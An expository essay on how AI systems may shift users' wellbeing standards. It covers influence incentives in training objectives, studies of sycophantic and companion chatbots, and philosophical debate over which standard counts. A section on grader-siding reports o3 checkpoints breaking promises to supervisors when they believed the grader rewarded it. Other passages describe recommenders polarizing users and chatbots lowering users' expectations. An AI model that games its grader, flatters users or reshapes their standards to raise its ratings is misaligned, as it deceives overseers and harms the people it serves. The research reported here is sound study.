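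Even if each round of training accounts for effects only one reply ahead, managers who keep the version with the best ratings after six months select for anything that raises ratings over that period, including a change in users' standards. This selection is slow and compares only a few versions, so it is much less likely than training to find a subtle way to change users.

### Influence incentives in causal diagrams

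A training objective has an influence incentive when it rewards a system for changing the person who supplies its score. Researchers can look for one before training by drawing a diagram of what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose designers want it to get clicks by showing people what interests them, not by manipulating their opinions. Arrows in the diagram lead from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and from the opinions to the clicks.

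Everitt and colleagues define an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X, such as the user's opinions, by asking what the system would score if only its effect on X were different. There is such an incentive if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the system's score and E is the average over chance. In the example with three policies, U is the report, X is the user's standard, and the optimal policy is policy B, which scores 7. Policy A would have left the standard at 0. Combining that standard with the wellbeing of 6 under policy B gives a report of 6 instead of 7, so there is an incentive to control the standard.

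Everitt and colleagues also prove that such a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the system's decision through X to its score. For an assistant trained on wellbeing reports, one path runs from the conversation to the report through the user's wellbeing, which is what the developer wants, and another runs through the user's standard. As long as both paths exist, the objective can reward the system for changing either the user's wellbeing or their standard. The result does not show how strong an incentive is, as they acknowledge, so we cannot use it to determine whether changing the standard is easier than helping.

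Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's way of evaluating things develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. If a developer could train on h itself, the best policy would be policy C, which raises the user's standard by 2 points. Carroll and colleagues would count this as an influence incentive, but Everitt and colleagues would not, because the higher standard would add nothing to the system's score. The narrower definition better fits the worry about user reports, which is that training will reward the change of standard itself.

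Simulations have shown systems acting on such incentives. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation by Evans and colleagues in which a recommender learned to polarize users with its early recommendations. Its later recommendations could then succeed more consistently by matching the users' new views.

### Scoring by the user's original opinions

Everitt and colleagues propose removing this incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not raise the recommender's score. They suggest training the model on posts that people saw one at a time, before other posts could influence them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, proposed the same solution.

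The solution works in the example. If the developer scores all three policies by the user's original standard, with k at 0, policy A gets 6.5, policy B gets 6 and policy C gets 7.5, so training now chooses policy C.

Predicting how the original user would respond is much harder with real reports of wellbeing. The recommender's developers know exactly which post they showed, so they need only predict the original user's reaction to it. To predict how the original user would rate her life in April, developers would also need to know what her life is like in April, and the only direct evidence is a report she gives by her new standard. They could try to predict the rating from facts such as her sleep, income and time with friends, but these leave out much of what matters to people.

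Removing one incentive may also leave another with the same effect. Carey and colleagues warn that this can happen when one variable is a proxy for another. If developers stopped using life ratings and instead rewarded an assistant for fewer complaints, the assistant could still earn rewards by teaching users to expect less.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extended the solution and tested where it fails. In their first example, a robot's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person blocks the short route. An ordinary optimizer pushes the person into the river. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each action as if the person were still on the short route, whatever the robot has done, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long route.

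They then simulated a recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Scoring the recommender as if it had not changed users' preferences slowed the drift and hardly affected its accuracy. But the preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method removes the reward for changing people, but it makes them safe only if they are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm.

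People's standards for rating their lives may not be stable in this sense. Benjamin and colleagues found that people's general tendency to give high or low ratings drifted within weeks, without any AI system trying to change it. An assistant with no incentive to lower its users' standards could still do so by accident. Measuring by the original standard also has a drawback, since Carroll and colleagues show that it can lock in views that a person would have had good reason to outgrow.

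### Models that side with their grader

Selection can strengthen only behavior that a model produces during training. If replies that lower users' standards are rare, training may never reinforce them. But a model that infers what earns a high score can use an approach that training has never rewarded.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports signs that training can produce such models. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's output. A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, so the researchers had to distinguish the two.

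Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

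A version from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On simpler questions of coding style, the models also sided with the grader against users and developers more often as training went on, although the trend varied between tasks.

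The researchers checked their method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which one each model favored. In the account's small example of the behavior, a late version of o3 received a request for a random odd number, along with stray data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

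In these experiments, the grader rewarded something different from what the user wanted. When users' own ratings are the grade, the conflict is between helping a user and raising that user's rating. A reward-seeking model with information about how people rate their lives could try to lower their expectations, even if it had not discovered this strategy by chance in training. Højmark and colleagues did not test this. They used versions of o3 without safety training, and their tasks did not involve wellbeing.

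## What studies of AI users can and cannot show

In several recent studies, researchers followed people for weeks or months as they used AI systems or stopped using them. In the best of these studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to systems, which is the most reliable way to find out what a system causes. But most of the results are self-ratings, and random assignment protects those from only some kinds of response shift.

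### What random assignment removes

Suppose researchers randomly assign students to get a wellbeing chatbot in September or wait until January. On average, the two groups start out alike in their wellbeing and in how strictly they rate it. Everyone's wellbeing starts at 6. By December, exams have lowered it by 0.5 points in both groups. Exams have also made all the students' ratings 0.3 points more lenient, because they now compare an ordinary day with the worst of exam season. The chatbot has improved its users' wellbeing by 0.2 points, but it has also taught them to expect less, which makes their ratings another 0.4 points more lenient.

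| | Wellbeing (h) | Change in standard (k) | Report (h − k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting group | 5.5 | −0.3 | 5.8 |
| Chatbot group | 5.7 | −0.7 | 6.4 |
| Difference | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The researchers would report a gain of 0.6 points, three times the real one. The leniency that came from the exams cancels out when they subtract one group's reports from the other's, but the leniency that came from the chatbot stays in the result:

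difference in reports = difference in h − difference in k

The experiment correctly measures the chatbot's effect on students' reports, but it cannot divide that effect into the two terms on the right. Recruiting more students would not help, because a larger sample reduces only chance error.

Even a shift shared by both groups does not always cancel completely. If the scale stretches in both, the difference between their reports shrinks, as the effects of life events may have shrunk in Harrison's study. This can make a benefit look smaller but cannot make it look like harm.

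The result also depends on what the control group does. If both groups talk to chatbots that differ only in manner, the comparison removes any change in standards that comes from talking to a chatbot at all, and leaves only the change that comes from the difference in manner.

### Flattering chatbots and satisfaction with other people

The closest evidence that AI can change people's standards comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The study included 1,364 American adults in four groups. Over three weeks, people in three of the groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The fourth group had no conversations with the AI. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could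 do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. People felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people's perception had changed rather than their behavior, and that effortless understanding from an AI system can "raise the bar against which human relationships are judged".

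If chatbot use raised people's standards for conversation, that would be recalibration. Someone might rate a dinner with a friend 5 instead of 6 because the friend interrupts and the chatbot never does. Reprioritization could also lower ratings, if people came to care more about feeling understood and less about having fun, and so could reconceptualization, if they began to think that a good conversation is one in which the other person agrees with them.

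But the friendships may really have suffered, since two people can spend as much time together as before and enjoy it less. The sycophantic version gave more self-focused advice than the other versions, and people who followed it may have had worse conversations. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants put more blame on the other person in a conflict, but twelve conversations might. The sycophantic group also felt almost as well understood by other people as the neutral group did (d = −0.08, not significant). If their standard for being understood had risen, that rating should have fallen too. Satisfaction with social interactions was also an exploratory measure, not a main outcome of the study.

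Even if the standard rose, the lower rating could still be accurate. Someone who now expects more from her friends may enjoy their company less, which is Fabian's reference point shift in the harmful direction. In that case, correcting her rating for the shift would hide a real loss of enjoyment.

When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 other people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week study, people also rated sycophantic conversations as more helpful and felt better after them. A developer who selected models by ratings of single conversations would therefore choose the version that left people less satisfied with their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Cheng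 and colleagues in which one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of taking AI assistants away from people who already used them. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites and checked whether participants complied.

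Loneliness fell further in the 14-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). This group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or on broader psychological wellbeing.

People answering a loneliness questionnaire report, for instance, how often they feel they lack companionship. Their answers depend on how much companionship they expect. People used to a chatbot's instant replies at midnight may expect less after two weeks without them, and then report less loneliness with no more company than before. Conversely, someone who starts seeing friends more often may come to expect it, and her answers would then understate how much her loneliness has eased.

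The reports of social contact help show whether participants' lives changed, because counting the people one has met does not require a standard the way rating one's loneliness does. The 14-day group reported more interactions each day, and the difference grew over the two weeks. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would previously have asked an AI assistant. Their social lives probably did change, though participants knew which group they were in, and some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

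It is less clear how much of the fall in loneliness came from the extra contact. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues estimated that time spent socializing accounted for 0.025 standard deviations of the fall and satisfaction with social interactions for 0.054. The larger figure depends on another rating, and a change in participants' standards could have shifted that rating along with the loneliness rating.

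The researchers also asked people in the 14-day group to describe how their social interactions had changed. In 41.5% of the answers people described an improvement, and in 42.3% they described little or no change. As with Kaiser's question about better and worse years, people were comparing two periods from one point in time. But Zhao and colleagues analyzed only the 14-day group's answers, and as Prati and Senik found, people who are satisfied with their lives tend to report improvement even when their ratings have not changed.

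Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group still reported less loneliness than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. That group also reported still using AI less, so the result does not show that the benefit lasts once people fully return to their old habits. However, usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use between the groups. Either a real change in social life or a change in the standard people use to judge their loneliness could last this long.

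Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the 14-day group completing the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 74% of the control group. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they can become less similar if different kinds of people leave each one. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for this and got similar estimates for the end of the two weeks.

One follow-up result is particularly open to explanation by recalibration. People in the 14-day group reported feeling more competent than the control group two weeks after the experiment, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not at the end of the experiment. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this effect may take longer to develop. People who had just got their assistant back may instead have been comparing themselves with how they had managed during the two weeks without it.

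### Friendlier and colder versions of the same model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 British adults to test whether a chatbot that acts like a friend benefits its users. The researchers made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a continuing relationship, while the coldest were formal and distant. Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

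The warm versions left people in a better mood than the cold ones, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. But after a month, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or in social health, which covered loneliness and social connections.

If the warm versions had improved emotional health by 0.2 standard deviations, response shift could have hidden the benefit only if those versions also made people stricter in their self-ratings by almost exactly 0.2. Such a close match would be a coincidence, so the equal reports are fairly good evidence that a month with a warm version is no better for emotional health than a month with a cold one. They don't show that chatbots have no effect on users' standards, because a shift of the same size in both groups would cancel out of the comparison.

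Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. After a month, those who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Talking about their feelings every day may have made them feel worse. It may also have taught them to notice worries they used to ignore, or to think of ordinary nerves as anxiety. This last change would be reconceptualization, and would lower their scores even if they felt the same.

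In the first session, people found the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the warmth and grew to like the plainer style. They add that developers who train on first impressions will overestimate how much people like a friendly AI system in the long run.

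Recalibration would produce the same pattern. In the first session, a participant could judge her chatbot only against others she had used, such as ChatGPT. After three weeks, she could judge it against her earlier conversations with it, and by that standard a warm chatbot and a cold one would both be about average. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable over the month, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that only the pleasure had faded. But people had found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful on average, so a changed standard had little difference to remove. If recalibration explains the pattern, first impressions may have been the better guide to which version people preferred.

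The mood ratings are stronger evidence that people really got used to the warmth. Participants rated their mood just before and just after each conversation, presumably using the same standard both times. A gradual change over the month in how they rated their mood would have affected both ratings and largely cancelled out. Yet the improvement in mood from talking to the warm versions shrank by 0.12 points per session.

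Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment without asking for a rating. At the end of the study, people could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. These people had reported more sadness when their conversations ended (65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 for the others). This is evidence that the sadness ratings can distinguish more attached people from less attached ones, but it is weaker evidence that an increase in one person's rating means she has grown more attached.

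### Surveys that follow users without an experiment

Other researchers have followed people who decide for themselves how to use AI. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who interacted intensively with chatbots at the first survey tended to keep doing so, and those who interacted intensively at the second survey reported lower wellbeing.

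These links are very small. Each additional standard deviation of early interaction predicted wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use. Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between early use and later wellbeing. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for part of the association. But the second survey measured later use, time with people and later wellbeing together, so their order is uncertain. People who were already becoming unhappy may have turned to chatbots and away from friends.

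A year is also long enough for standards to change in either direction. Someone who has spent it with an always attentive AI companion may rate her friendships more strictly, as Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest, and her wellbeing score may fall even though her friends treat her the same as before. Another user may see fewer people and stop expecting visits, so his score stays level even as he becomes more isolated. Without random assignment, the survey cannot even account for changes in standards unrelated to AI, such as those that come from growing up or leaving home.

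The main finding of Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude, the company's own AI system. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of their use. On Claude.ai, time spent and number of conversations were almost unrelated to wellbeing. Using AI on purpose rather than out of habit correlated with life satisfaction (0.17), feeling capable (0.21), relationships (0.29) and self-knowledge (0.36).

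Some of this contrast between deliberate use and minutes of use may come from how Anthropic measured them. People rated both their wellbeing and how deliberately they used AI, and Benjamin and colleagues found that some people give higher ratings than others whatever the question. That habit alone would produce a positive correlation between the two sets of ratings. It could not produce one between wellbeing and minutes of use, because the minutes come from computer records. So the correlations do not show that intention matters more than time.

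Life satisfaction barely changed over the six months, but people's sense of their own capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell by 0.27. A quarter of that age group thought AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

If young people's skills declined, the lower ratings are accurate. But a student who watches Claude write in seconds what takes her an afternoon may think less of her own writing, even if it is as good as it was in March. According to Faisal, Anthropic found that rising use of Claude did not explain the fall, and pointed out that many young people start school or a new job in September. That could also lead to recalibration, since a new student or employee is surrounded by more experienced people. A test of writing or arithmetic at both times would show whether their skills had changed.

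Only 28% of the first group answered the second survey, and Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Faisal quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, who thought validated measures would have been "fairly easy" to use. They would have made the results easier to compare with other studies, but people who answer a questionnaire twice can still understand its questions differently the second time, even if it was validated at one point in time.

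### How the effects compare with recalibration in patients

The most encouraging experiment tested Flourish, an app built around a wellbeing chatbot called Sunnie. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American students either to use the app at least twice a week or to join a waiting list. Students with the app reported more positive feelings than the waiting group after four weeks (d = 0.23) and after six (d = 0.33). Their loneliness also fell faster, and their mindfulness and flourishing held steady while the waiting group's declined. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

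The gain of 0.33 is about as large as the typical recalibration in studies of patients, where the median is 0.22 and the adjusted average is 0.30. If the app had shifted students' ratings by 0.22, their real gain would be only 0.11 if they had come to rate themselves more generously, or 0.55 if more strictly. The other effects in these experiments are smaller. A shift of less than half the patient median could produce the whole fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found during the two weeks without AI.

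The similarity in size shows only that recalibration of an ordinary size could make a large difference to such results, not that any took place. Using an app for roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week gives students much less reason to change their standards than an illness would. The patient figures also measure how far standards moved over time, often without a control group. If all the students had recalibrated by 0.22 over the semester and the app had added a tenth of that amount for its users, recalibration would account for only about 0.02 of the difference between the groups.

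The results also count against a general change in how the students rated their feelings. Someone who judges her emotional life more leniently should report less anger and anxiety as well as more calm, but negative feelings did not differ between the groups. Any recalibration would have to be limited to positive feelings, which is possible because the app's exercises include writing down three good things. This exercise might lead students to count a pleasant walk to class as happiness when they used to ignore it, but it might equally lead them to enjoy the walk more.

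The app's other benefits could each involve their own kind of shift. A student might feel less lonely because she now counts Sunnie as company, which would be reconceptualization. The app also recommends gratitude and time with other people, and students who came to value these more might rate their lives higher without their circumstances changing. For mindfulness, the shift could hide a benefit, because a student who learns what paying attention to the present involves may realize how rarely she does it and give herself a lower score than before, much as the participants in Howard's communication course judged their dogmatism more harshly.

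Students also knew whether they had the app, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Cachia and colleagues accept that they would need a control group using another app to rule this out. Such a group would control for expectations and the effects of regular attention, but not for a change in standards that only Flourish causes.

Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report in their main texts a then-test, anchoring vignettes or a test of measurement invariance, which might have revealed such a change. Both could easily have asked some of the extra questions these methods use. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, could have had every group rate the same description of an evening with a friend before and after the three weeks. If only the group using the sycophantic chatbot had rated it lower afterward, that would have been direct evidence that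 the chatbot had changed their standard.

Existing data would allow a partial check. Kirk et al. and Zhao et al. gave people questionnaires with several items about loneliness and wellbeing before and after the experiment. Researchers could fit Oort's model to each group's answers and test whether the relations among the items changed in one group but not the other. For loneliness, this might show that people who gave up AI changed their answers about having someone to turn to more than would be expected from their other answers. This test would not detect a shift that affected every item equally.

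## Whose standard counts after a person has changed

Even if a study proved that an AI system had changed its users' standards, that would not show harm. Good therapy, education and recovery from illness also change how people judge their lives. Anyone who calls such a change good or bad has to choose a standard to judge it by, and the person who changed has held at least two, one before the change and one after.

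The crash patient came to value friendship more than mobility, so her overall rating fell less than it would have if she had still weighted them as before.

We can compare her with an invented man who has talked to a companion chatbot for six months. In January his friends visited about once a week. He wanted to see them more often, so he rated his social life at 6. By July they visit once a month, partly because he has stopped inviting them. He now thinks that is all anyone can expect of friends, and he rates his social life at 7. By his January standard, his social life in July would be a 4. He would now rate January at 7 as well, because he no longer sees the point of weekly visits.

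| | Patient, before and after the crash | Chatbot user, January and July |
|---|---|---|
| By the earlier standard | 8 to 5.6 | 6 to 4 |
| By the later standard | 8 to 6.8 | 7 to 7 |
| Ratings given at the time | 8 to 6.8 | 6 to 7 |

Many people would admire the patient and worry about the chatbot user. Both come out worse when judged by their earlier standard than by their later one, so neither always using the earlier standard nor always using the later one fits both reactions.

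### The earlier standard

One argument for using the earlier standard is that the person held it before the system had any influence. A developer who scores a chatbot by that standard gains nothing if the chatbot lowers the person's standard later. Using the earlier standard also protects people's commitments. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied with her fast food, but the assistant would have failed her by her original standard.

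But the earlier standard may be the worse one. In another of their examples, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that keeps serving his original preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. The crash patient chose her old weights without knowing what life with a disability was like, and it is hard to see why they should take priority over what she has learned since.

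### The later standard and the then-test

There is a strong argument for using the later standard in the patient's case, because the person who holds it is living the life in question and usually knows more about it. But if the later standard always counted, any influence that changed a person's standard would be justified by its own success. The more completely a chatbot lowered a user's expectations, the more sincerely he would say he was content, and his answer would count as evidence that the chatbot had helped him.

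Researchers who use the then-test in effect choose the later standard, since people rate both the present and the past by it. The chatbot user would rate both January and July at 7. The test would rightly remove the one-point rise in his original ratings, but it would show no change, even though he has lost two points by his January standard.

This does no harm if people have only relabelled the scale. The man who rated his back pain lower after renal colic would agree with his earlier self about whether his back had improved. The choice of standard matters when what people want has changed, and the then-test cannot show whether it has.

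### A standard endorsed on reflection

Some philosophers and economists would ask what the person would want under better conditions. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe these idealized preferences as those a person would typically have with rational reflection, full information, enough time and no pressure. This approach doesn't favor either the earlier or the later standard. The patient would probably keep her new priorities after thinking hard about everything she can no longer do, but the chatbot user might not keep his if he noticed that his friends come less often because he stopped inviting them.

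But nobody can observe what a person would conclude under such conditions. Carroll and colleagues point out that one philosopher's version of the ideal judge had to be omniscient, and that there is no reliable way to correct people's real answers for their biases. Franklin and colleagues raise the deeper problem that the conditions themselves favor calm, rational thought. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A developer who estimates what users would want on reflection may end up with what the developer thinks they should want.

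### Adaptive preferences

A standard independent of the person's view would count some things, such as health, freedom and company, toward wellbeing whether or not the person misses them. The main argument for it is that people can be content because they have learned to want too little.

In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences and explained them with the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox cannot reach the grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. If only the fox's preferences count, nobody makes him worse off by keeping the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for withholding them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant an unconscious process that relieves the pain of wanting something out of reach. He did not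 say what is objectively good for a person.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge a society by what its members are able to do and be, not only by how satisfied they are. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum argues that habit, fear, low expectations and unjust conditions distort people's choices and even their wishes for their own lives. She describes women who had taken part in a government consciousness-raising program. When asked what its biggest change had been, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now." The program had changed what they would tolerate, and Nussbaum approves because she has an independent idea of how people should be able to live.

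By Elster's test, the patient resembles the fox more than the chatbot user does, though most people would say the opposite. She cares less about something she can no longer have, whereas he could have kept in touch with his friends all along. Nussbaum's approach explains the worry about him better, because losing touch with friends counts as a loss even if he doesn't feel it. But if mobility counts in the same way, her approach also gives reason to doubt the patient's contentment.

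Critics find it disrespectful to tell disabled people that their satisfaction is merely adaptive, because doing so questions their rationality and can exclude people whom others already ignore. The philosopher Begon replies that "adaptive" has two meanings. It can mean that a preference is a poor guide to what is good for the person, or a poor guide to what society owes them. Calling a preference adaptive questions the person's judgment only in the first sense. On this view, the patient can be right that her life is going well and still be entitled to a ramp at the library. Likewise, the chatbot user's contentment does not settle what the company owed him.

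### Whether patients or the public should value health

Health economists face a practical version of this dispute. Many health services compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which are years of life multiplied by a weight for quality, where 0 is death and 1 is full health. The weights can come from patients who value their own condition or from members of the public who value a description of it.

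Suppose the public gives life with a certain disability a weight of 0.4, while people who live with it give it 0.7. A cure that lasts ten years is worth 6 QALYs by the public's weight but only 3 by the patients'. A treatment that keeps someone with the disability alive for ten years, without curing it, is worth 4 QALYs by the public's weight and 7 by the patients'. Using the patients' weight therefore raises the estimated value of extending their lives and lowers the estimated value of curing their disability.

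In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) collected arguments from 82 articles on whether patients or the public should judge how good or bad a health state is. Those who favour patients say that the public overlooks adaptation and dwells on the worst parts of a condition. Those who favour the public say that patients may deny how ill they are or forget what full health is like. Some also mention the "happy slave", who prefers slavery to freedom even though slavery damages their interests.

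Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients rate their condition more accurately than the public does, mainly because they know it better. They treat who should decide how to spend public money as a separate question, and regard arguments about taxpayers' rights as irrelevant to how good or bad a condition is. They also doubt that patients bias their answers to get treatment, since patients often rate their condition higher than the public does, which makes a cure look less valuable.

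The gap between the values given by the public and by people with the condition varies in size and direction. In *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D*, the British public valued most states of impaired mobility lower than people with impaired mobility did, by 0.039 on average. That difference is small but probably large enough for a patient to notice. *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* cites two meta-analyses with conflicting findings on whether there is a systematic gap. People who have experienced mental illness may give it lower values than the public does.

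In *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) mention this last finding and also distinguish between kinds of adaptation. They say that learning new skills or taking up different activities may be laudable, while denial and lowered expectations may be less desirable. The patient who put more into her friendships seems to fit the first group, and the chatbot user the second. Real answers are often harder to classify. One person with a spinal cord injury explained an answer about walking by saying, "I just kind of took it as wheeling." A researcher could treat that interpretation as an error or as a sensible view of what walking is for.

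As a compromise, Brazier and colleagues suggest that the public should value health states after learning more about them. In one study, people valued life with rheumatoid arthritis more highly after listening to recordings of patients describing how they had adapted to it. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring a reflective standard. But Brazier and colleagues note that the main evidence that such people are better informed is that their values move closer to the patients', which assumes that the patients are right.

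Sweden's guidelines prefer the values of people who have the condition. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, uses the public's values instead. The public's standard changes too. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt a new set of public values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article from the drug industry's trade association, the ABPI. NICE had argued that the old set, based on data from the early 1990s, probably no longer reflected what people care about.

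The new values affect patients whose health has not changed. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reviewed past decisions on non-cancer medicines that improve quality of life without extending life. In all 11 of these decisions, the medicine became less cost-effective under the new values. NICE expects a disproportionate adverse impact on some disabled people and plans to brief its committees about it.

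### Carroll and colleagues on changing preferences

Developers who train an AI system also have to choose a standard, even if they do not realize it. Carroll and colleagues made the choice explicit in a formal model. The usual model of a decision problem has situations s, actions a, probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and a single reward function. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation:

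T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

is the probability of moving to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′, and

R_θ(s, a, s′)

is the value that a person in state θ places on that step. The same step can therefore have different values from the viewpoint of different states, including states that the person left long ago or has not yet reached.

In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his original state. He values each step as follows:

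| Bob's state | Recommender does nothing | Recommender shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose there are three steps and Bob starts in his original state. If we score each step by his values at the time, showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so the best policy is to convert him. Converting him scores 300 if we apply his final values to all three steps. If we apply his original values instead, it scores −300, and the best policy is to leave him alone.

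The person's original state is not a safe standard in general, as their example of Derek shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would make him miserable. A system that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would come to hate every step.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Effect on Bob | Main fault |
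|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Converts him | Rewards changes that pay off later |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
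| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, if the system does not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Rules out helpful changes too |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Still favors clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody selects as correct | Depends on the selection | Somebody has to select it |
| ParetoUD | All of them | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

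ParetoUD is their own proposal. It allows a policy π only if every cognitive state that the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

where EU is the expected total reward. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other can improve on for one state without making it worse for another. This would allow some influence. A counselor who strengthened the patient's friendships would be helping her by both her old weights and her new ones. But the rule also covers states that only manipulation could produce. If a chatbot could turn her into someone who prefers to be alone, that possible self could veto the counselor's help.

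Carroll and colleagues also give a reason to think that no formula of this kind will always work. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energized she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the recommender, yet Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, so a rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike.

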